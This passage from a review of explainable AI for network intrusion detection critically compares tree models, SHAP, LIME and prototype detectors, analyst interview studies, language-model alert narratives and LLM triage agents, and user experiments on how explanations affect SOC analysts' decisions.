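They also cite studies in which trees scored 0.99 or more on several other data sets. The neural network had only two layers of ten nodes each, so it was not a strong baseline. But a larger one could hardly have improved on 0.999.

They also argue that explanations of neural networks are too unstable to use. On the flood data, SHAP's top features changed when they changed the random seed, the batch size (how many examples the network processes at a time), or the training method. A run with several settings changed at once shared only one top feature with the run in which they changed only the training method. Accuracy barely changed. But each change produced a newly trained network, and two networks can reach the same verdicts for different reasons, so SHAP may have described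 each one correctly. This differs from LIME giving two answers about the same detector.

The researchers' own trees also changed with the seed. On the 5G data, the tree's top two features were Seq, probably the record's position in the capture, and the source's time-to-live. Both could easily be quirks of the test network. That is easier to notice because the tree is readable, but it also makes the tree's near-perfect accuracy weaker evidence that trees would work on a real network. The same doubt applies to the high scores that other studies report on UNSW-NB15.

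An ordinary decision tree also cannot do every job, because it needs labelled attacks, and a SOC may have few of them or receive them late. PCA, LOF and autoencoders need only a reference set. The isolation forest works without labels too, but its output combines many random trees that no analyst would read. On Denzel and colleagues' data, it caught 99% of anomalies with 55% precision, while the Anomaly Transformer caught 96% with 99% precision.

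Sequences are another difficulty, because a tree evaluates each flow using only that flow's features. Adding a feature such as the number of ports contacted in the past minute could let a tree catch the SYN scan with one readable rule, but an attacker who probes one port an hour would evade it. A neural network that processes sequences can learn some of these patterns without anyone choosing the time window, although the length of those sequences limits what it can learn.

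Trees can also grow too large to read. The decision tree that Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene trained could be up to 30 levels deep, so the explanation for one alert could have up to 30 conditions. Subasi and colleagues drew only the top three levels of theirs. A full path is always faithful, but an analyst may find a list of five features from SHAP easier to use, even if it is approximate.

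Newer comparisons support part of the case for trees. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared several types of detector on traffic from connected devices. With only features describing flow behaviour, two kinds of tree ensemble and a neural network all had an F1 of about 92.6%, which suggests that the features limited performance more than the type of model did. With a feature set based on timestamps, the two ensembles reached 99% and 97%, while the neural network fell to 84%. Attacks on a test network often run on a schedule, so the trees had probably learned when the attacks ran. Tree-based detectors may be better than neural networks at exploiting such patterns.

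Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned to read flows as text. The two tied when trained and tested on the same data set. On a different network, XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher, and RoBERTa wrongly flagged 78% of harmless flows. When attackers altered their traffic to avoid detection, RoBERTa did better by about 17 points at a medium level of alteration. XGBoost combined 100 trees, too many for an analyst to read, so a SOC would still need SHAP or a similar method to explain its alerts.

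XSEC is a compromise between a readable tree and an opaque neural network. It learns ten typical patterns, or prototypes, for each class, and each prototype has a fixed mask that selects a few features. The detector classifies an event by how closely it matches the prototypes and builds the explanation from the masks of the best matches. On the network data, it was 99.15% accurate, against 99.42% for an ordinary neural network. Explaining the whole test set took five seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for SHAP and about two hours for xNIDS.

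XSEC's masks limit which features it can have used, which is an advantage over explanations computed afterwards. But a neural network still compares the selected features with a prototype, so the explanation doesn't show which values would have changed the verdict. Subasi and colleagues recommended prototypes as an alternative to feature lists, but XSEC's prototypes are points in an abstract space that an analyst can't interpret, and its explanation is still a ranked list of features.

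## What do analysts need from an explanation, and can feature scores be turned into it?

XSEC, SHAP, LIME and AE-pvalues all give the analyst a ranked list of features. Whether that list helps depends on what analysts want to know when they open an alert, which several research groups have asked them.

### What practitioners saw and asked for

In a 2020 study, six US Navy analysts tried two machine-learning tools for network security. According to Eriksson and Grov, the analysts mistrusted or misused the tools because they did not understand how the tools arrived at their scores. One analyst lost trust in a tool that gave only a score. Some of the problems had little to do with machine learning, such as the missing documentation and inconsistent screens that Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) mention in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*.

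Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten staff at one SOC, most of whom had a master's degree and rated themselves as experienced. The staff saw the signature alert for a SYN scan described earlier and a neural network's alert in three versions: unexplained, with LIME and with SHAP. The explained versions listed the three highest-scoring features, with a summary of the training data and a short text on how to read the scores.

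The interviewees found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, but rigid. They thought the explained alerts gave a broader view of the data, and one said that SHAP and LIME showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking". But the explanations were not enough to base a decision on, and nobody could see how to influence the network's future alerts. The interviewees did not expect either kind of alert to save time.

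Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in 2021 and 2022, including front-line analysts, team leads and managers. They described four kinds of explanation for an alert, such as a file flagged as malicious: the features that mattered most, the tool's confidence, similar known files, and the file's history. Participants thought feature lists were useful for checking the tool, but they wanted context to understand the event and decide what to do. They also worried that explanations could overload or mislead analysts. Most saw wrong verdicts, especially false alarms, as a bigger obstacle to using machine learning than the lack of explanations.

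The largest study is by Rastogi and colleagues, who surveyed 248 SOC professionals and then interviewed 24 (nine from Tier 1, 11 from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3). The survey included screenshots of two dashboards with feature scores, confidence scores and attack timelines. Interviewees said they looked first for a short summary, indicators of compromise (such as an address or domain tied to known attacks) and a recommended action.

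The requests in the three interview studies overlap a good deal:

| What practitioners asked for | Who reported it | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What to do next | Eriksson and Grov, Mink and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues | The SOC's procedures |
| Why the alert fired | Eriksson and Grov, Rastogi and colleagues | The rule or the detector |
| What happened with earlier alerts like it | Eriksson and Grov, Mink and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues | Past cases |
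| How it connects to other alerts | Rastogi and colleagues | Alert correlation |
| What the machine does and who uses it | Eriksson and Grov, Rastogi and colleagues | The asset database |
| How often this detector is right | Eriksson and Grov | Past verdicts |

Feature scores can help with only the second request. The others need records that the detector never receives, which is another instance of the semantic gap. Some of these requests are simple to meet. For example, Eriksson and Grov's interviewees wanted to know whether a sensor sits in front of the firewall or behind it, because that determines which traffic it can record.

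### Who wants to know about the model?

The studies disagree about how much analysts want to know about the detector itself. Eriksson and Grov planned to hide the model's workings but reconsidered when many interviewees asked for more than SHAP and LIME provided. Rastogi and colleagues found that participants rarely mentioned using feature graphs or uncertainty figures in real time. One Tier 2 analyst would "look at the key analysis and immediate actions first". Another participant found explanations of the whole model less useful than explanations of individual alerts, the opposite of what Eriksson and Grov's interviewees wanted.

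Time pressure probably accounts for much of this. Eriksson and Grov's interviewees discussed one prepared case with no other alerts waiting. The analysts who passed over feature scores in the later study were mostly talking about triage, and several said the scores could help in a longer investigation.

Analysts' needs also seem to vary by tier. In Rastogi and colleagues' interviews, Tier 1 analysts preferred short summaries, Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that linked alerts across systems, and Tier 3 analysts wanted to see model internals. The Tier 3 result is tentative because it rests on only four people. In the Navy study, neither education nor years in the job predicted how well an analyst did with the tools, but six people are too few to be sure.

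The disagreement also shrinks once we specify what "more about the model" means. Eriksson and Grov's interviewees wanted to know which attack technique the model was meant to detect, who had built it and how well it had done in the past. An alert can give this information in two lines, and a Tier 1 analyst can use it immediately. On the network with a million flows a day, telling analysts that 9% of the detector's alerts are real might affect triage more than any list of SHAP values, but it might also make them close alerts too quickly.

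### A trust curve drawn from interviews

Rastogi and colleagues explain these preferences with a general model, the trust–explainability curve. Trust is low when an alert comes with no reason, rises as the explanation gets more detailed, and falls again when the detail becomes overwhelming. Trust peaks at a different level of detail for each role.

The curve comes from coded interviews, not an experiment, though the idea is plausible. The researchers divided the interview transcripts into statements, coded each one for trust and amount of detail, and averaged the trust scores at each level of detail. If an analyst promised to trust a system that "summarizes the threat quickly", they counted this as high trust at moderate detail, even though the analyst had not used such a system.

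The paper prints 20 of the coded statements, from ten analysts. Averaging them gives this:

| Level of detail | Statements | Average trust, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

Trust rises with the level of detail, with no sign of a peak. Six analysts have one statement at each of the medium and high detail levels, and all six scored higher at high detail. Any fall may be in the statements that the paper omits for lack of space. The coding is also hard to follow. In one statement coded as high detail, an analyst praises recommended actions because they reduce panic, which sounds like a request for a short alert.

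The researchers used these interviews to design CORTEX (not the 2025 paper of the same name mentioned earlier). It would show a Tier 1 analyst a summary and a recommended action, and add timelines and then feature scores as the case moved up the tiers. It is doubtful that anyone has tested it properly. In a box near the end of the paper, the researchers report that analysts triaged ten alerts with basic explanations and with CORTEX, and that the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The box doesn't give the number of participants or how many verdicts were correct. A quotation in it refers to a pilot study, but the methods section, which covers the survey and interviews at length, does not mention one.

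The box also reports that participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% without it. That is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified, because this measure would count an analyst who trusts a confident false alarm as a success.

All these studies record what people say they want. Mink and colleagues say they do not try to generalise from 18 people, and Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through contacts may have favoured well-connected analysts. More seriously, participants in the Rastogi study were willing to accept output from less accurate models if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported, so an explanation that analysts like could make a poor detector more dangerous.

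One analyst in that study reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that the team would learn from experience to recognise the rest. But analysts may never look at a closed alert again, so a SOC may not find out which explanations were wrong.

Fieldwork avoids part of the problem because researchers can watch what analysts do. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues used fieldwork to study language models, with two graduate researchers spending six months in a working SOC.

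### From features to security terms

Even if analysts don't want raw feature scores, software might turn the scores into something they do want. EXP-SEC, a framework by Kumar and Thing, tries to do this for neural-network detectors in three steps.

The first step isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. In the SYN scan, these would be the probes from 10.0.0.99. Isolating them is useful even if the later steps fail, because an analyst can open the packets and read them.

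The second step finds the groups of features that mattered. xNIDS also groups related features, but EXP-SEC allows the groups to overlap and gives some more importance than others. Suppose the number of SYN packets contributes 0.3 to the scan's score, the number of ports contacted contributes 0.3, and the small number of packets per connection contributes 0.1. If each feature can belong to only one group, the SYN count might go with the other TCP flags, and the analyst would see "TCP flags, 0.3" and "connection pattern, 0.4". If the SYN count can also belong to the connection pattern, that group totals 0.7 and describes a single behaviour.

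Because the two groups overlap, their totals add up to 1.0, although the features contributed only 0.7. A tool that displayed these totals as shares of the score would mislead analysts.

The third step translates the features and groups into security terms, in several stages. For example, many SYN packets to many ports might become "port scan". The network produced only a score, so the translation adds a claim about which behaviour the score reflects.

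Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC beat xNIDS on measures that judge whole groups of features and allow for overlap. The two performed similarly on the usual single-feature measures, such as how much the listed features influence the detector and how stable the list is. The single-feature measures give a more neutral comparison, because the group measures match what EXP-SEC was designed to do. None of these measures tests whether the final security term is correct.

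*DeepWeave* (2026) reduces the need for translation by putting readable rules inside the detector. In one version, only a rule can raise an attack alert, so every alert comes with the rule's name. In a looser version, a neural network can raise alerts alone, but a rule still supported every alert in the tests. The rules caught between 80% and 99% of the attacks in each class, so their precision did not come from ignoring most attacks. The researchers report that the rules' conditions match known behaviours such as credential guessing and service discovery.

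Security terms can also imply more than the evidence supports. Dhanuka and Rastogi analysed a web-server attack with PROVEX, and their table of important events gives the shell's connection to an outside address the role "exfiltration", meaning the theft of data. The connection's weight of 0.72 shows that it mattered to the anomaly score, but not that any data left the machine. The intruder could have used the same connection to fetch another tool.

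### Templates and language models

The most predictable way to put feature scores into words is a template, a fixed sentence whose blanks the software fills in. For the server that sent 30 megabytes at 3 a.m., a template could produce: "This server sent 30 MB at 03:00. Its nightly backups average 28 MB." Both figures come from the logs, and the analyst can probably close the alert after reading the second sentence.

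Somebody has to write a template for each behaviour in advance, so an unforeseen combination of features gets a vague sentence. A template can also be wrong if it relies on the SHAP value alone. A positive SHAP value for duration means that the duration raised the score, which can happen when a connection is unusually short as well as when it is unusually long. A template that always renders this as "unusually long connection" could therefore misdescribe a SYN scan, whose probes last almost no time. The template also needs the feature's value and its normal range.

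A language model needs no prepared sentences, and some researchers give one the SHAP values and ask for a paragraph. *PAIEL* (Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, 2026) explains a single packet by drawing on the specification of its protocol, which is firmer material than the detector feature scores it leaves out.

PAIEL extracts a packet's main fields, including the code for the operation the packet requests. It looks up that code in a database made from the protocol's specification and searches the specification for related passages. It then condenses what it found and passes everything to a language model, which writes the explanation. The researchers tested it on two protocols: BACnet, which controls equipment in buildings, and DNP3, which power companies use.

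One BACnet packet asked a device to write a record with the data "12" to a file. The language model alone incorrectly described the data as 12 bytes long, but with the specification it correctly described 12 as the value to be written. Such errors were rare. One of the researchers, a network expert, rated the accuracy of the explanations at 4.86 out of 5 for the language model alone and 4.84 for PAIEL. Relevance rose from 3.18 to 3.82 with the specification.

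Seven SOC analysts then compared the two on packets from their own alerts, and rated them from 1 to 5:

| What the analysts rated | Language model alone | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Faster understanding of the impact | 3.86 | 4.57 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Readability | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Telling normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

The analysts clearly preferred PAIEL, but the speed figures are impressions rather than measured times. PAIEL did no better than the language model alone on the last row, which matters most for triage. An analyst who knows that a packet writes 12 to a file still has to find out whether anyone authorised the change.

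The paper also reports a "faithfulness" score of 0.876 for PAIEL on BACnet. This is the share of statements in the explanation that the retrieved text supports, as judged by another language model, so about one statement in eight lacked support. The score does not measure how well the explanation reflects why a detector raised an alert.

### What fluent text can hide

A sentence based on feature scores can easily claim more than the scores support. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a SHAP chart in which a flow's duration and bytes per second raised the score most. Its suggested sentence for an analyst's report describes large transfers, persistent connections and uneven packet sizes "consistent with exfiltrating behavior".

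Little of that follows from the chart. Bytes per second measures speed, not volume, and the feature cited for uneven packet sizes is a count of packets. The chart doesn't show which way the data went, so a large software download would fit it equally well.

Rastogi and colleagues' sample narrative for CORTEX has similar gaps. It summarises three log lines: a failed password for the user "admin", a successful switch from admin to root (the account with full control), and an outgoing connection using netcat, a common networking tool. The narrative describes these as brute-force access, then privilege escalation, then potential data theft. But one failed password is not a brute-force attack, and no line shows the attacker logging in. The narrative also cites an entry for the Windows command shell in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, although the log comes from a Unix-like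 system.

An analyst could spot these errors within a minute with the three lines on the screen, but not from the narrative alone.

Some tests of machine-written text check only its form. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examined detection rules written by language models and found that detection software could read up to 90% of them, but experts judged only 37.5% to be correct and fit for use. Many rules were too general or contained invented logic. The panel was small, with 14 of the 137 people invited having replied by the first deadline. Unlike these rules, an explanation in prose doesn't even have to pass a syntax check.

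The explanation matters more when a language model investigates the alert itself, because analysts may then read only its verdict and reasons. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, tested five ways of organising an agent for this task. Each design judged 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, by searching the surrounding logs. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so newer models may do better with the same designs.

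The agents' transcripts clearly show one cause, which is that the agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. One design, which used each search result to choose the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty and 30.3% when at least one search found records.

Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal. The alert was harmless in 937 of them (82%), the same share as in the whole sample, so an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Yet "no related suspicious activity found" in a report would sound like a reason to close the alert.

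Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. In the first design, the agent made 74 of the 95 changes without any new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted what it already had. The agents also searched no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissed alert may get no further review.

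The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges the verdict. The third decides, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

That is a large improvement in detecting one kind of attack activity, website scanning. Two types of website scan produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA caught 217 of them. It caught only one of the other five, missing all three alerts for scans of network services and one of the two for an intruder gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but an intruder gaining higher privileges is the most serious of these attacks for a SOC to miss.

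In one of AIDA's cases, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The first agent classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. It wrote that the logins were too close together for a person, looked like a script and matched the ATT&CK technique for abusing valid accounts. The second agent responded that this technique would match every successful login, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same records. The logins were harmless, but an analyst who saw only the first agent's explanation would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

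### One SHAP table rewritten as an alert

The table that Eriksson and Grov showed their interviewees is a good test of how much an alert can get from feature scores:

| Feature | Value | Importance | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto | ipv6-no | 0.18 | No next header for IPv6 |
| sttl | 254 | 0.14 | Time-to-live from source to destination |
| swin | 0 | 0.09 | TCP window size announced by the source |

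The heading also gives 8.2 as the sum of the importance scores. SHAP values should add up to the rise in the network's score, which cannot exceed 1, so 8.2 is probably a misprint for 0.82. If so, the three features account for half of the rise.

The first row means that the packet's header is marked as having nothing after it. Such a packet contains no TCP data and so has no TCP window, which means the 0 in the third row is probably a filler value. If so, the first and third rows describe the same fact. Because a SYN scan uses TCP, this flow was not part of one, so the interviewees were comparing a signature alert and a SHAP explanation for different traffic.

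The second row is misleading as well as redundant, because Eriksson and Grov trained their network on UNSW-NB15, where time-to-live reveals which test machine sent the traffic. The only useful fact left is the unusual protocol, which the interviewees considered important.

Suppose that the flow went from 10.0.0.99 to 10.0.0.100, and that software looked up everything else the analyst needs. With invented details, the alert could look like this:

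| Part of the alert | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Possible reconnaissance: 10.0.0.99 probing 10.0.0.100 | Flow record, and the attacks in the training data |
| What happened | 10.0.0.99 sent packets with 120 different protocol numbers in two minutes. | Flow logs |
| Why it fired | One packet had a protocol that ordinary programs hardly ever use. With an ordinary TCP flow in its place, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.35. | SHAP, then a new run of the detector |
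| Caution | The time-to-live also raised the score, but it is not a sign of an attack. | SHAP, and a check of the training data |
| Context | 10.0.0.99 is an office laptop and not an approved scanner. | Asset database |
| Track record | 9% of this detector's alerts last month were real. | Past verdicts |
| Next step | Ask the user whether anyone ran a scan, and list the other machines that the laptop contacted. | SOC procedures |

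For the third line, the software has to change the protocol and the window size together, because a TCP flow with a window of 0 would itself be unusual. The second line adds the most to an analyst's understanding, because 120 protocol numbers in two minutes suggest a search for the protocols that the target accepts, which no score for a single flow could reveal.

A Tier 1 analyst may need only the title, the context and the next step, with the other lines one click away. SHAP contributed to two of the seven lines. If 10.0.0.99 were the organisation's own vulnerability scanner, the SHAP table would be the same, and only the context line would show that the analyst should close the alert. That line depends on the accuracy of the asset database. If the database still lists a retired scanner's address as approved and an intruder gets that address, the context line will wrongly indicate that the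 alert should be closed.

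## Do explanations lead analysts to better decisions?

The rewritten alert looks more useful than the SHAP table it replaced, but only an experiment can show whether it helps analysts make better decisions. Researchers have run few such experiments. More often, they have asked people for their opinions or used a program in place of the analyst.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, analysts judge the same alerts with and without the explanation. Nobody can judge an alert afresh a second time, so researchers usually split the alerts into two sets and the analysts into two groups. One group sees set A with explanations and set B without them, and the other group sees the reverse. Both versions must show the detector's verdict, because otherwise any gain might come from the verdict alone.

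The test also needs alerts that the detector got wrong. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance, which is following a wrong verdict, and under-reliance, which is overruling a right one. In an ordinary queue every alert carries the verdict "attack", so an analyst who over-relies on the detector escalates false alarms. If a tool also clears events as harmless, over-reliance can mean missing an attack, which is usually far worse. Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, because an analyst who agrees with every verdict of a good tool is still right most of the time.

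The participants should be working analysts, since other people may not know what ordinary office traffic looks like. The test should also measure how long they take, because one extra minute of reading per alert would add 18 hours of work a day on the network described earlier. It would help to ask for their reasons too, because a correct verdict can rest on a wrong reason, as Moosmann and colleagues found.

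### A trial with 167 analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, came closest to this design, although the trial used emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, not network alerts. A Microsoft AI agent had given each email a verdict and a short written reason. Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside the company to three groups. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and 56 analysts saw its verdicts and reasons. The other 59 received the emails with the agent's suspected attacks first, but did not know that an agent was involved.

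Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. One was a harmless email labeled "malicious". The other was a malicious email labeled "not malicious", with a plausible reason taken from a similar harmless email.

| Agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Judged correctly without the agent | Judged correctly with verdict and reason |
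|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Not malicious, correct | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 1 | 83% | 54% |

Accuracy, weighted by the number of emails, rose from about 68% to 83%. But analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of these queues, so it was reasonable for them to agree with those verdicts.

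The agent did much less damage when it wrongly called an email malicious than when it wrongly called one safe. The gap between 52% and 46% is small enough to be chance, and analysts with the agent spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. They seem to have checked the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious and accepted it when it called one safe. A SOC whose software closes alerts with a written reason should therefore worry more about those reasons than about the ones attached to escalated alerts.

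The trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts, because nobody saw a verdict without a reason. It does give an upper limit for the productivity gain. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that the agent made no mistakes and that analysts skipped everything it cleared. With a less accurate agent and more attacks in the queue, the estimate was 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and the other 17% from the verdicts and reasons together.

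Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. But analysts in the control group, who saw no verdict, caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, so a SOC could instead send analysts a random sample of cleared emails with the verdict hidden. The planted reasons may have been more or less convincing than the ones the agent would write for its own mistakes.

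### Fewer features for 13 beginners

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on network alerts. The assistant of the same name learns which groups of features past analysts consulted and suggests groups to look at for a new alert. The researchers had no records from real analysts, so they trained it on programs that had learned to investigate alerts by trial and error.

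Of the 13 participants, 12 had never used an intrusion detection system. All 13 sorted alerts into six classes, four for attacks and two for harmless events ("background" and "benign"). In one condition they saw all 83 features in the data set. In another they saw only the features ContextBuddy selected, and in the last they could switch between views or choose features themselves. Each condition had four alerts: an attack and a harmless event that the researchers' classifier had labelled correctly, a false alarm, and an attack the classifier had missed. The table shows how many participants classified each alert correctly.

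| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Switchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised attack | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognised harmless event | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| False alarm | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Missed attack | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations, out of 7 | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants saw SHAP charts in all three conditions and reported using them about equally, at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5. The conditions differed in the number of features on the screen, so the rise from 65.4% to 86.5% supports the practitioners who asked for short summaries but provides little evidence about whether SHAP helped anyone.

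Even the benefit of a shorter list is uncertain. ContextBuddy has a separate classifier for each combination of feature groups and calculates SHAP values for the combination shown. Participants with the short list therefore probably saw evidence from a different model, which may have favoured the right answer more strongly. After the study, participants described the switchable condition as two versions of ContextBuddy that sometimes presented different evidence.

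The most interesting result for a SOC is on false alarms, which account for seven of the 11 extra correct answers, but each participant judged only one false alarm per condition. The first two conditions used two false alarms in total, and the classifier was close to undecided on both. It gave one a 39% probability of being a password-guessing attack and a 38% probability of being background, the correct class; for the other, the figures were 40% and 33%. A participant who answered "benign" instead of "background" would apparently have got no credit, although a SOC would have closed the alert either way.

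The poor result in the switchable condition may have little to do with switching. That condition always came last, when people were more tired, and always used the same four alerts. Its false alarm was also harder, since the classifier gave the correct class a probability of only 13%.

People did best with the short list but reported slightly less trust with it than with all the features. The difference, 0.28 on a seven-point scale among 13 people, could easily be chance. Still, a team choosing between these two designs by trust ratings would have picked the one with 11 fewer correct answers.

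### Four ways to explain a recommendation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Every alert came with an AI recommendation and one of these explanations:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
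- two or three sentences of prose
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the verdict, for example that the alert would matter less if the source address were not on a threat list
- a hybrid, with a confidence bar on display and prose one click away

| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload, out of 100 | Trust, out of 100 | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
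| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Prose | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The biggest gap is the lack of a condition without explanations. People might have scored 60% or 80% unaided, so the table can rank the explanation styles but can't show that any of them helped. The data for this baseline may exist, because participants made a first judgement before reading the explanation. The paper reports how often they changed that judgement, but not how often it was right. It also counts changes from right to wrong the same as changes from wrong to right.

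The trust column has a similar weakness. Rajhans calls it trust calibration, which would normally mean that people trust the tool more when it is right, but the scores come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted it. A high score could equally mean over-reliance. The paper does not state how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so nobody can work out how often participants followed a bad one.

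Novices tended to accept the prose explanations uncritically, while several practitioners were reluctant to trust them, which fits the phishing trial. Prose was also the quickest style to use, so if Tier 1 analysts in a hurry behave like the novices, they may check the most convenient explanations least.

The reported statistics look stronger than the data allow. Each style had 96 decisions. If those were independent, a gap between 71% and 82% would have a p-value of about 0.07, but the paper reports 0.002. Comparing each person's results across styles can make a test more sensitive, but with only four decisions per person in each style, chance would still have a large effect. The 17-percentage-point gap between the confidence bar and the hybrid is more reliable.

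Counterfactuals imposed the highest workload, though participants took only 4.5 seconds longer with them than with prose. All four times were around 20 seconds, so participants were probably judging from what was on the screen rather than investigating. Rajhans, a software engineering manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the paper's design advice as preliminary.

### Opinions instead of decisions

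In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh asked people to rate a detector but not to triage alerts. They built the detector from tree ensembles and explained its output with LIME. It was 99% accurate on its test data. Nine people filled in the questionnaire: three academics, three machine-learning engineers, two frequent Stack Overflow contributors and one cybersecurity engineer.

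Six of the nine experts trusted the model because of the explanations, and three wanted more detail. Five thought they might use it when making decisions, three were unsure and one would not. The researchers conclude that experts can rely on a detector of this kind, but the questionnaire measured only their willingness to do so. To show that this trust was justified, the researchers would have had to give the experts some wrong verdicts and check that they caught them.

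*PIXAL* (2022) has the same limitation. It presents a tool to help people reason about anomalies. The three professional data analysts interviewed thought the tool effective, but the paper does not compare their conclusions with and without it.

### When a program plays the analyst

Simulations can cover far more alerts than any group of people, but the researchers have to decide in advance how the analyst behaves. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, studied how a tool should present its confidence. Their argument starts from costs. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed attack), and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Escalating is cheaper when

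p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09, that it is real. An analyst who waits for a confidence of 0.5 will therefore close many alerts that were worth escalating. On the earlier network, where 8.7% of alerts were real, the average alert would fall just short of the threshold. If a missed attack were 20 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.048 and the average alert would be worth escalating. Each SOC has to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and that choice strongly affects which alerts are worth escalating.

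Chowdhury and Tanvir applied three escalation rules to the UNSW-NB15 data. The baseline escalated every alert with a score of at least 0.5. The second rule represented analysts who see raw confidence scores and escalate only at 0.7 or above. The proposed rule corrected the scores to better match the true frequency of attacks, then escalated alerts with a corrected score of at least 0.09.

| Detector | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
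|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression | 0.09, corrected scores | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest | 0.09, corrected scores | 77 | 18,007 |

Any lower threshold would miss fewer attacks and raise more false alarms, so the table mostly shows the effect of lowering the threshold. The researchers chose 0.7 as the threshold for people who see raw scores, so the table can't show that people actually wait for a score that high. It also doesn't test another part of the proposal, the display of uncertainty, in which the tool escalates alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 even if they fall below the threshold. A threshold of 0.09 already escalates all of those alerts. The researchers have designed a study with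 40 people, 15 of them practitioners, but have not yet run it.

*Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses explanations to decide how to change a detector's settings. The researchers trained a random forest on UNSW-NB15 and used SHAP and LIME to find that it was flagging large but legitimate transfers. They then adjusted the alert threshold and the triage rules, and report that the false alarm rate fell from 18% to 6%. They state clearly that the "analysts" in the paper are preset rules.

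This is a sensible use of explanations, but the experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement. The researchers planned to compare the detector alone, the detector with explanations, and the detector with adjustments based on the explanations, but they report no separate results for the three. They did not try tuning the threshold without explanations or recheck how many attacks the adjusted detector caught. The starting false alarm rate is also puzzling. The random forest's reported precision of 94.8% and detection rate of 96.1% imply a rate of about 3% to 5%, depending on the share of attacks in the test data, which is already below the 6% reported after the adjustments.

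The nearest thing to a test of explanations for outlier scores also uses simulated analysts. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that reveals an event's features one at a time, most suspicious first, until the analyst has seen enough to call it an anomaly. The fewer features the analyst needs, the better the explanation. The byte count alone might be enough for the big-packet flow described earlier, but the analyst would need both features for the small-packet flow.

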